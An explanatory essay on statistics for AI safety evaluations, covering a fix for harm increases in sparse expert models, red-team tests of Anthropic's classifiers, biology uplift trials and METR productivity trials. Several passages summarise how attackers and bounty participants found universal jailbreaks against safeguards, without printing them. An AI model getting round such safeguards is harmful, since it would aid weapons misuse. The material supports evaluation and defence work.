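| Model | Original ASR | Change, AI judge | Change, human labels (clearly harmful only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 46.6% | +18.4 points | +13.6 points |
| OLMoE | 24.2% | +9.5 points | not labelled |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 43.6% | +6.6 points | +2.5 points |

Two other models became safer, by 5.3 and 4.2 points, so the effect depends on the model. Testing accuracy would have revealed little about these changes in safety, because scores on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, fell by at most 1.8 points. Qwen1.5 refused 18.8% of safe prompts, down from 24.0%, so a test of over-refusal alone would have made the faster version look better.

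The human labels show differential judge error. Using fewer experts produced more partial answers, and the main judge labelled about nine in ten of these as harmful. When the annotators also counted partial compliance, their estimate of the rise for Qwen1.5 increased to 17.0 points, close to the judge's 18.4. The rise for that model holds under either definition, and its 95% interval is 9.5 to 19.1 points when only clearly harmful responses count. The result for DeepSeek is much weaker. The rise could be chance when only clearly harmful responses count (p = 0.088), but it is 4.7 points when partial ones are included (p = 0.007).

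The researchers measured rerun noise by running each original model four more times with the prompts in a different order. Across 84 comparisons, up to 12.5% of prompts changed label, but the net change never exceeded 2.75 points. Four comparisons reached p < 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. A rise of 2.5 points is therefore within the range of rerun noise, but a rise of 18.4 points is far larger.

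Their fix, SafeStart, uses all the experts while the model reads the prompt and writes its first eight tokens, then switches to fewer. With SafeStart, the remaining changes on the 472 requests were −0.6, +0.6 and +1.3 points for the three affected models. It kept at least 85% of the speed-up with 8 or 32 requests running together. In simulated live serving on Qwen1.5, it kept 60 to 65% of the speed-up at one to four requests per second, partly because the version without the fix wrote shorter answers. An operator should therefore measure how much of the speed-up SafeStart keeps under its own traffic.

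### Showing that harm has not increased

None of those three changes was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the fix restored safety, since a test with few prompts would rarely find a significant difference. To show that two versions are about equally safe, an evaluator has to first set a margin, the largest difference that would be acceptable, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

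An equivalence test does this in both directions. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues set a margin of 3 points and called a change equivalent to zero if its 90% confidence interval lay entirely between −3 and +3. They used 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit. Over the three affected models together, the change with SafeStart was +0.4 points (interval −0.6 to 1.6), which passes. With the second judge, it was +1.5 points (interval 0.2 to 2.8). This also passes, but the whole interval is above zero, so SafeStart may leave a small increase in harm within the margin.

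A non-inferiority test checks only whether the new version is unacceptably worse. The researchers used one on 889 new requests that had played no part in designing SafeStart, with an analysis they had fixed before generating any responses. The upper end of the 90% interval had to be below +3 points:

| Model | Change with fewer experts | Change with SafeStart | Non-inferior to the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
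| Qwen1.5-MoE | +21.4 points | +0.6 points | Yes |
| OLMoE | +10.3 points | +0.8 points | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +5.8 points | +2.6 points | Not shown |

DeepSeek's estimate of 2.6 is below the margin of 3, but its interval extends past 3, so the data neither rule out an unacceptable rise nor prove one. This held-out test is stronger evidence than the results on the first 472 requests, because the researchers set the margin for those requests only after two models had run.

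Choosing a margin means judging how much added harm is acceptable, and the same absolute margin allows a larger relative increase when the starting rate is lower. A 3-point rise from OLMoE's 24.2% would mean about 12% more harmful responses. Another model in the study, GPT-OSS-20B, complied with only 1.7% of plain requests, so a 3-point rise would nearly triple its rate. For a model that rarely complies, the evaluator should set a much smaller margin and will need many more prompts to test it.

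The same reasoning applies to the cost side of a safeguard. Suppose the company will accept up to 1 point more over-refusal. Of its 2,000 harmless prompts, 16 were newly refused and 4 newly answered. The table compares this with a test a quarter of the size that gives the same rates:

| Harmless prompts | Newly refused | Newly answered | Rise | 90% interval | Exact McNemar P | Within the 1-point margin? |
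|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 16 | 4 | 0.6 points | 0.2 to 1.0 (0.97 before rounding) | 0.012 | Yes |
| 500 | 4 | 1 | 0.6 points | −0.1 to 1.3 | 0.38 | Not shown |

The larger test finds a statistically significant rise in refusals and also shows that the rise is acceptable. The smaller test finds no significant rise, but it can't show that any rise there may be is acceptable. A company that reported only statistical significance would therefore look better if it ran the smaller, less informative test.

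Anthropic's summary of its 2025 classifiers describes the refusal rate on real traffic as not statistically significantly higher with the classifiers. The rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Sharma and colleagues calculated error bars for each rate separately, which ignores the pairing between the two arms. A classifier placed around a model can add refusals but can't remove any, so if the same 5,000 conversations and responses went through both arms, the classifiers added 19 refusals and removed none. That difference would be highly significant under McNemar's test, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points for the rise. The increase is small, but there is no reason to doubt that it exists. Sharma and colleagues also found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry, which the average hides.

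### Assessing a developer's report

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the successor to those classifiers, is one of the more complete public reports on a safeguard built for a live product. It gives robustness, refusals and compute use for four versions. In the newest, a probe that uses very little compute reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier.

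The researchers measured harm by paying people to attack each version. The attackers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Model it protected | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the first version |
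|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The saving in compute is the most convincing result. If the first version's overhead was close to the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, 3.5% of that overhead is about 0.8% of the compute needed to run the model, which agrees with Anthropic's figure of about 1%.

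Refusals fell by less than the 87% implied by the paper's headline comparison of 0.05% with 0.38% from 2025. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals over an unprotected model, measured on different conversations with classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. Compared with the previous generation in the same table, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. They were lower still in the two intermediate versions, so the last step made the system much cheaper to run but increased refusals. The 0.050% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a system usually scores real traffic without acting on it. It counts everything flagged, including any harmful requests, so it slightly overstates how often the system would refuse harmless ones.

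The rate of vulnerabilities fell from 0.0187 to 0.0051 per thousand attempts, but the second figure is based on only one vulnerability. If the two versions were equally robust, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The 95% interval for the production version runs from almost zero to 0.028, which is above the old version's rate. These calculations understate the uncertainty because they treat attempts as independent, although one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea. The versions also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of model matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection, which is plausible, but they did not test it here.

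The report therefore supports a claim that the new system costs far less and refuses somewhat less than the last generation. It gives no sign that the new system is less robust, but it doesn't establish that the system is more robust. Every version in the table has a safeguard, so the comparison also can't show how much harm the system prevents compared with having none. Readers have to go back to the 2025 results for that, and those concern an older system.

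### Users who adapt

Testing a safeguard against a fixed set of attacks can show what share of those attacks it stops, but not what people will find once they see which requests get through and adjust the next one. A developer can also improve the score by blocking the particular attacks in the set. The 99% figure in *Redeploying Fable 5* is for a technique that researchers at Amazon had already reported, so it measures how well Anthropic fixed that problem and is little evidence of how well the safeguard would stop a new one.

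Anthropic's classifiers show how large the gap can be. Sharma and colleagues found that the 2025 version stopped more than 95% of the automated attacks and that no single transformation of the prompts obtained answers to all ten test questions. Anthropic then ran a public bounty programme for breaking the system, and someone found a universal jailbreak, one that works across most forbidden questions. In later tests by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers found four attacks that got the last-generation system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail, after an average of 27 hours of work. Nobody in the bounty programme found one that extracted near-complete detail from the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools.

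SafeStart has the same limitation on a smaller scale. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues didn't test it against attackers who knew about it. They did try other published templates, and under one of them a model called Ling-lite showed a rise of 12.5 points with SafeStart, compared with 6.8 points for the faster version without it. A user who tried a handful of public templates could find such a weakness without knowing that SafeStart existed.

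An evaluator can get closer to real misuse by letting people attack the safeguarded system and adapt as they go, then reporting how many took part, how long they worked, what they were paid and how soon the first one succeeded. If nobody breaks the system, the result is evidence only for the amount of effort spent. In one test, attackers worked for about 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak. If every hour had the same chance of success, that result would still be compatible with one universal jailbreak every 580 hours. The chance of success probably rises as attackers learn, and after one of them publishes a working method, other people can use it in minutes.

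Harmless users also adapt. A chemistry student whose question is refused may rephrase it or give up, but a test on a fixed set of harmless prompts counts one refusal either way. The company would have to track what users do next to learn how much each refusal hinders them.

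## Testing what a capability adds for people

An uplift trial measures what an AI system enables people to do. Evaluators randomly assign people to work with the system or with a stated alternative, usually the internet, and compare how well the two groups do. Without random assignment, people who choose to use AI might do better because they are more skilled or motivated. People in the AI group normally keep their internet access, so the trial estimates what AI adds to a search engine.

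Uplift trials are usually less precise than paired tests on software. Researchers can give a chatbot the same prompt with and without a safeguard, but a person who repeats a task has already practiced it. Researchers therefore compare separate groups of people, or give each person different tasks with and without AI.

A benchmark is quicker to run than a trial with people, but it doesn't test how well a person can use the model. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a researcher who helped run a large laboratory trial recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work. A novice has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and carry out the procedure by hand.

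A model's benchmark score can overstate or understate how well people perform with its help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had access to language models with the models working alone. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49% and the novices with AI scored 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the best model alone scored 21% and the novices with AI scored 28%.

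*BioTIER* (2026), which presents a refusal benchmark, objects that uplift studies are too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of the model alone. Speed is a real problem, since the laboratory trial occupied a team of four for over a year, according to the METR post, and AI companies released four new frontier models in that time. Cost is a weaker objection, since the trial's $1.9 million was less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark. The post proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on each model.

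### Nine successes among 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and assigned 77 to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Those in the AI arm could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before assignment, so the arms differed only in access to the models. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which arm each sample came from.

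The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the internet arm (6.6%) did. The reported one-sided P of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, four or more of the nine successes would fall in the AI arm about 76% of the time.

| Outcome | Internet arm | AI arm | Ratio | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
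| Cell culture, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The primary result suffers from a floor effect, meaning the task was so hard that almost everyone failed with or without help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. The internet arm had five successes, so the AI arm would have needed 13 for a significant result, a rate more than two and a half times as high. A two-sided test would need about 320 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

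The trial still rules out large differences in percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference in completion runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. This excludes both the 21.6-point gain that the researchers had planned for and the 15-point gain, from 12% to 27%, that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted. But the same data are also consistent with completion being 2.6 times as likely with AI, because the completion rate was so low that even this ratio would be a small difference in percentage points.

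Hong and colleagues looked for smaller effects using outcomes that more people could achieve. The gain in cell culture reached significance only among the 128 people (64 in each arm) who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Having AI might have affected who kept attending, so this comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment. Cell culture was also one of four tasks tested separately without correcting for multiple comparisons, and its P value of 0.025 would not pass a Bonferroni correction for four tests.

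The researchers also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. A larger share of the AI arm reached 21 of the 22 steps. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts at the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounted for this put the probability that AI helped people progress further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. This is moderate evidence that AI helped with intermediate steps.

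After seeing how few people finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). That interval includes both a lower chance of success with AI and a much higher one. The figure is also for a single task rather than the whole workflow; for the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Anyone who quotes "1.4 times" as the trial's result should give the interval and say that the analysis was post hoc.

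Finishing the workflow is the endpoint closest to the ability that matters for risk, but few novices managed it. Measuring intermediate steps reveals smaller effects, but a person who gets from the second step to the fifth may never finish. The best remedy is to run a pilot large enough to find tasks that a moderate share of the internet arm can complete, and to fix a measure of partial progress in advance. Hong and colleagues had registered a milestone for each task, but most of the milestones came too late in the procedure to help much.

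The researchers also made two changes before learning which arm each result belonged to, so they couldn't choose the changes to favour either arm. They lowered the success threshold for one task because the original was unrealistic with the materials provided, and they replaced a statistical test that relies on large samples with Fisher's exact test.

The participants' behaviour may explain why models with strong benchmark scores helped them so little. In the AI arm, 40% of participants never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and people in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. On a task that involved choosing materials, participants in the AI arm made their first requests sooner but were no more likely to request the right materials. The METR post suggests that a trial like this might understate how much a model could help people who had more time to learn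 to use it.

### A larger gain at the computer

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reached a much more alarming conclusion with models from the same period. They gave 57 novices tasks from eight biology benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest, and reported that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those with only the internet.

The 4.16 figure is almost certainly an odds ratio, which divides the odds of success in one arm by the odds in the other. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Zhang and colleagues label the interval around their estimate (2.63 to 6.87) as an odds-ratio interval, and they report that AI raised adjusted accuracy from approximately 5% to over 17%. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise 5% to 18%, which fits, while being 4.16 times as accurate would raise it to 21%. The novices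 with AI were therefore about three and a half times as accurate as those without it. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, repeats the mistake that they were "4.16 times more accurate".

In the study, ten people without a science background answered questions from six of the benchmarks, alternating between the AI and internet conditions in a fixed order. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer coding tasks, typically one each, in only one of the two conditions. The results on the six question benchmarks therefore come from just ten people. Some of them may have been unusually good at using AI, since the researchers mention that some participants had experience evaluating or prompting language models. Asking more questions makes the result more precise for those ten people, but not for novices in general.

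Results varied widely between benchmarks. Scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on a virology test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on a test about human pathogens. On one coding task both groups scored zero, another floor effect. On a long virology task the internet group scored slightly higher, 58% against 53%. The researchers had given participants the paper that described the central method, so they did not have to find it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of what AI could have added. This task illustrates how a stronger baseline reduces uplift, although an omission in the instructions also affected it.

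The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. But on those four, the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30, so the comparison isn't at equal effort.

Zhang's results differ from Hong's mainly because of the tasks. Zhang's participants answered questions at a computer, and a model can supply answers directly. About 80% of the novices with AI asked for direct answers to key questions. Hong's participants worked in a laboratory, where a handling mistake can ruin the result even if the model's answer is correct. Zhang's participants could also gain credit on each question separately, while Hong's primary outcome required success on three difficult tasks.

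The two results also differ less than the headlines suggest. Zhang and colleagues call a gain of roughly 12 percentage points in accuracy substantial, while Hong and colleagues report a slightly larger gain in cell culture, 13.5 points, as non-significant. The ratios to baseline differ much more (about 3.5 and 1.25) because the baselines were about 5% and 55%.

### Ratios, differences and odds

The choice of scale matters even more when a company has tied a decision to a particular scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. The card calls this a controlled trial but doesn't state that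 Anthropic assigned people at random.

| Comparison | Baseline | With AI | Ratio | Difference (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, core workflow | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 | 0.78 |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | +13.5 | 1.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, virology test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | +22.6 | 7.1 |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.7 | +17 | 2.2 |
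| Anthropic, Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.5 | +38 | 5.1 |

Opus 4 has the largest difference in the table, while the virology test has the largest ratio. All three figures for Opus 4 are arithmetically correct, but a score on a marking scheme isn't a probability, so converting it to "odds" only rescales it.

Anthropic used the ratio, which it reports as 2.53, presumably calculated from unrounded scores. It had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below the lower threshold, but its odds ratio would be above the upper one if the same thresholds were applied to it.

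The sample was too small to show which side of 2.8 the true ratio was on. The card reports the scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13% without explaining the ±. The table gives approximate 95% intervals under three possible meanings, assuming nine people in each group:

| If ±13 is | Interval for the difference | Interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The standard deviation of people's scores | 26 to 50 points | 1.7 to 3.6 |
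| A 95% confidence interval for the mean | 20 to 56 points | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| The standard error of the mean | 2 to 74 points | 0.8 to 7.5 |

Every interval for the ratio includes 2.8. The ratio is also very sensitive to the baseline group's mean, which is the denominator and the smaller of the two means. If one of the nine people in that group had scored 45 points higher, the group's mean would have been 30% and the ratio 2.1. Anthropic judged the result too close to the threshold to rule out the higher level of risk, so it released Opus 4 with stronger protections as a precaution. Given these intervals, Anthropic's judgment was better than treating 2.53 as a pass.

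The baseline also limits how high the ratio can be. Nobody can score above 100%, so the highest possible ratio is 100 divided by the baseline score. In this trial the maximum was 4, so no model could have reached the 5 that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk, even with perfect plans. Once the baseline group scores above 36%, no model can reach the 2.8 threshold either. With a baseline of 40%, a model that helped everyone write a perfect plan would have a ratio of only 2.5.

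The card gives a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the ratio of 5. If this means a difference of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach from a baseline of 25%. If it means a score of 80%, it was achievable and would remain a usable warning however high the baseline rose.

The measured uplift also depends on the endpoint. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, with or without Claude. If Anthropic had counted only plans free of critical failures, all the groups would have scored zero and the trial would have shown no uplift. The marking scheme showed a large improvement in the plans, but it is uncertain how much closer that improvement would bring someone to a working weapon. Anthropic acknowledges that written plans are a much weaker proxy for real events, which also depend on practical skill, materials and persistence.

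A threshold based on the difference from the baseline mostly avoids the ceiling problem. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used one in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study of 527 non-experts who wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. An increase counted as material only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and was at least 10% of the measure's range. On a scale from 0 to 100%, a model can meet the 10% requirement unless the baseline is above 90%.

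The increase also had to appear in two comparisons. One was between people who wrote a plan with AI from the start and people who wrote one without it. The other was between plans that people wrote without AI on the first day and their revisions of those plans with AI on the second. Only the radiological results met the standard, and Amazon then added protections and repeated the test. The study also illustrates that a model can give good advice without providing material uplift. Experts rated at least 19% of the sampled AI-assisted work as expert-level in every domain, including those that didn't meet the standard.

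In the second comparison, nobody revised a plan without AI, so any improvement includes what people would have gained from another day's work. Adding a group that revised its plans with only the internet would have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of the extra day.

Differences and ratios both depend on the baseline chosen. Anthropic's threshold was set relative to what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. This keeps the baseline from rising as AI spreads, but the gain attributed to a new model may include help that older models already give.

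### Developers who would not work without AI

Trials of useful work have the same statistical problems, and METR found another that gets worse as AI improves. Its trials measured how long experienced open-source programmers took on tasks in their own projects. The programmers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Randomizing tasks instead of people lets each programmer work both with and without AI.

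| Trial | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In the first trial, which used data from February to June 2025, tasks took longer with AI. The later estimates suggest faster work, but both intervals include no change. The reported percentage also depends on the measure, since 18% less time per task means 22% more tasks per hour.

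The second row covers only the developers who agreed to come back, and their tasks were different. The difference between the first two rows therefore doesn't show that AI went from slowing these programmers down to speeding them up, even though it would be statistically significant (P of about 0.02) if the two samples were independent.

METR (2026) considers the later data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

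Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI halves the time for three and makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 85. If the developer withholds those three, the trial will show no effect. That estimate would be correct for the seven submitted tasks but too low for all ten.

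*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a pattern that fits this explanation. The estimated speedup was 6% overall and 12% for tasks that developers had predicted, before assignment, would be much shorter with AI. If AI would have sped up the withheld tasks at least as much as these, leaving them out lowered the average.

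METR lists several other problems. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept work without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks once they learned they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is. Hong and colleagues could count dropouts as failures, but an abandoned task has no completion time. Developers also struggled to record their hours when they did something else while an AI agent worked, and some reported that the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions.

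Most of the selection problems would make AI look less useful than it is. METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. The bias also grows with the speedup the trial is meant to measure, because the more AI helps people, the less willing they are to work without it.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that set everyone the same tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding work, but might not resemble what they normally do. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also stop them from choosing among tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts might enrol, and the trial would need more people for the same precision.

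A newer METR survey, published in May, avoids the refusals by asking people for their own estimates. Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026 (METR, 2026). The first estimate is for a time when METR's trial was finding that AI made tasks take longer. The survey and the trial used different participants and measures, so both results could be right, but self-reports are weak evidence of the size of a gain. METR's staff, who know about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects that the highest estimates are exaggerated.

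The time AI saves can also differ from the value it adds, because AI changes which tasks people choose. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, notes that estimating how long an engineer would have needed to produce the same code by hand gives only an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineer would have built less or built something else. Suppose an engineer uses AI to make a tool in 2 hours that would have taken 20 by hand, but nobody would have spent 20 hours on it. The gain is the value of the tool minus the value of whatever the engineer would otherwise have done in those 2 hours, rather than 18 hours saved.

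## How the make-up of the sample changes the gain

The developers in METR's trial could change its result by choosing which tasks to submit. The gain in any evaluation depends on which cases the evaluator includes and in what proportions. The company measured its new signal on a set of conversations in which 1% were harmful, so it knows the gain only for that mix.

Suppose it wants to use the classifier in another product, where 0.1% of conversations are harmful. Rates this low are realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the TPR and FPR stay the same, the gain in net benefit at prevalence π is:

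Gain = π × ΔTPR − (1 − π) × ΔFPR × t/(1 − t)

Here ΔTPR and ΔFPR are the new version's rates minus the old version's, and t is the action threshold. Per 10,000 conversations, this gives:

| Cut-off | Prevalence | Extra harmful ones flagged | Extra harmless ones flagged | Gain in net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (review) | 1% | 5 | 100 | +3.0 |
| 2% (review) | 0.1% | 0.5 | 101 | −1.6 |
| 20% (block) | 1% | 15 | 40 | +5.0 |
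| 20% (block) | 0.1% | 1.5 | 40 | −8.6 |

The lower prevalence cuts the number of extra harms caught by nine-tenths but leaves the number of extra false alarms unchanged, so both gains become losses. The gain is zero at a prevalence of about 0.41% for review and 0.67% for blocking.

The AUROC doesn't reflect this, because removing harmful conversations at random leaves fewer pairs to compare but doesn't change the share that the classifier ranks correctly. The AUROC gain stays at 0.028. The NRI also stays at 0.178, because each of its components is a share within one group.

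The calculation assumes the company keeps its cut-offs at the same scores, although those scores overstate the risk in the new product. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, describe how to correct predicted risks when a study has a different prevalence from the population of interest. For the company, the correction multiplies the odds of harm by about 0.1. A score of 20% then means a risk of 2.4%, and a score of 2% means a risk of 0.2%. To keep reviewing conversations with a risk of at least 2%, the company would have to raise its review cut-off to a score of about 17%.

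The table has no counts at 17%, but the counts at 20% should be close. At 20%, the signal catches 1.5 more harmful conversations and raises 40 more false alarms, which is a gain of about 0.7 with the review weight of 1/49. The signal could therefore still help reviewers in the new product. The loss at review came from keeping the old cut-off.

As Cook warned, the TPR and FPR may also change with the mix of cases. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016), a medical test developed where a disease is common typically has a lower sensitivity and a higher specificity where the disease is rarer. Fewer false alarms would help the company, but if the TPR gain at the old blocking cut-off stayed at 15 points, the rise in FPR would have to shrink from 0.40 points to 0.06 for blocking to break even. The company can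 check the FPR fairly easily, since almost every conversation in the new product is harmless.

### Correcting an enriched test set

A representative test set for a rare harm takes a lot of labeling. If 0.01% of conversations are harmful, evaluators would have to label a million to find about 100 harmful ones. So they often build an enriched test set, with a much larger share of harmful cases than in real use, and then have to weight the results.

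Suppose the new signal takes a lot of compute, so the company runs it on all 100 harmful conversations but on only 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones, chosen at random. At the blocking cut-off, the new version catches 15 more harmful conversations and flags 4 more harmless ones. Without weights, the gain is 15 − 4/4 = 14 per 1,090 conversations, or 128 per 10,000. With weights, each harmless conversation counts as ten because it had a one-in-ten chance of selection. The gain is then 15 − 40/4 = 5.0 per 10,000, the same as in the full set.

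Weighting corrects the bias but makes the estimate of the gain noisier. In the full set, the harmless conversations contribute about ±5 of uncertainty to the gain at blocking. In the enriched set they contribute about ±17, because the weights also multiply each chance flip among the 990 by ten.

Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, tested this correction on a breast cancer model. Their full cohort had 4,377 Dutch women, 163 of whom developed breast cancer within ten years. They repeatedly drew samples of those 163 women and 163 of the others, and compared the results with those from the full cohort. They measured ranking with the C-index, a version of the AUROC for events that happen over time.

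| Measure | Full cohort | Sample, weighted | Sample, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-index | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Observed cancers divided by predicted cancers | 1.69 | 1.68 | 18.38 |
| Gain in C-index from adding genetic data | 10% | 10% | 7% |

Prevalence alone can't explain why the unweighted C-index was wrong. Among the women without cancer, those whom the study had followed for longer were more likely to be chosen. When the researchers also matched these women to the cancer patients on non-genetic risk, the unweighted gain from genetic data fell to 4%. With weighting, the gain was 10% in both designs.

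Evaluators of AI safeguards do something similar when they match each harmful prompt with a harmless one that uses the same vocabulary. These pairs help find over-refusal, but they produce a higher FPR than ordinary traffic would. Weights can correct this only if the evaluator knows how likely each harmless prompt was to enter the test set. If someone wrote the harmless prompts by hand, no such probability exists, and the evaluator needs a separate sample of ordinary prompts.

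### Task difficulty in a pooled score

A different mix of cases can change the AUROC even when prevalence stays the same. The clearest evidence comes from failure predictors, which use an AI agent's actions so far on a task to estimate whether the run will fail. An operator could use the estimate to stop the run, try again or switch to another model.

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, explain the problem with a toy world. Half the tasks are easy and half are hard. A model succeeds on 90% of its runs on easy tasks and on 10% of its runs on hard ones, and otherwise the result is pure chance. A predictor knows only whether the task is hard. To calculate its AUROC, draw one failed run and one successful run at random:

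- In 81% of pairs, the failed run is on a hard task and the successful one on an easy task, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 18%, both runs are on tasks of the same difficulty, so they tie and count as half.
- In 1%, the failed run is on an easy task and the successful one on a hard task, so the predictor ranks them wrongly.

The AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. But when both runs are on the same task, the predictor's AUROC is 0.50, because it gives every run of a task the same score, however the run is going. The 0.90 also depends entirely on the mix of tasks. With success rates of 70% and 30%, the same predictor would have an AUROC of 0.70, and if all the tasks were equally hard, it would have 0.50.

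In general, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

Pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within tasks + (1 − λ) × AUROC between tasks

The weight λ is the share of failed–successful pairs in which both runs are on the same task. It is usually tiny, because any one task supplies few of the runs.

To see whether real agents behave like the toy world, Shi and Assunção took 3,492 runs, 994 of which failed, in which seven models each tried to fix 500 software issues from SWE-bench Verified. They trained predictors on the text of the runs and focused on the 2,840 runs still going after 20 steps. In 99.66% of the pairs of one failed and one successful run, the two runs were on different issues. A score based only on how many of 16 other models had failed to fix an issue reached a pooled AUROC of 0.92, while the predictors trained on the text reached about 0.62.

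They then measured how much reading the run added to a baseline that used the issue's difficulty and the identity of the model. For the predictor that used everything up to step 20, pooled AUROC changed by −0.001 (90% interval −0.003 to 0.000). In all 18 versions they tried, the change was statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of ±0.02.

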